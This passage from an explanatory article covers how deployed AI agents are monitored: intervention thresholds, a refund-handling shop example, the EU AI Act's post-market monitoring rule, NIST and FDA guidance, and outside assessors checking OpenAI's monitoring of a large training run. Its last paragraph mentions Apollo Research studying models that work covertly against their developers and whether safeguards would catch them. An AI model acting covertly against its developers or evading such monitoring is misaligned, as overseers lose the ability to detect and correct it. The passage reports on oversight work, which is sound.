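Someone must also have the authority to act on each rule without calling a meeting. On June 27, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI now wants clear thresholds for intervention and the ability to halt a run when an agent crosses them. For the shop, a sensible default is to send disputed refunds to people as soon as the estimated error rate passes the limit, and to require a written reason from the person on duty for letting the agent continue to handle them.

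### Official requirements

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The article doesn't set a sample size or a tolerable error rate. An agent that handles refunds for kettles probably falls outside the high-risk category, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness or their right to public benefits would generally fall within it.

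In the United States, NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI, by Rao and colleagues, describes the difficulties but doesn't set rules. Brawand and colleagues note that NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) framework for medical software both call for continuing evaluation after release. They also cite a 2021 review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such evaluation. Singapore's financial regulator urges banks to match their controls to the risk, according to The Business Times. The regulator has also published more detailed guidance on when an agent's action should go to a person.

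Judging by their general terms, none of these texts would help the shop decide whether 200 labels a week are enough. Outside assessors may eventually provide some evidence on what works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems, partly to meet a commitment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model doing so.
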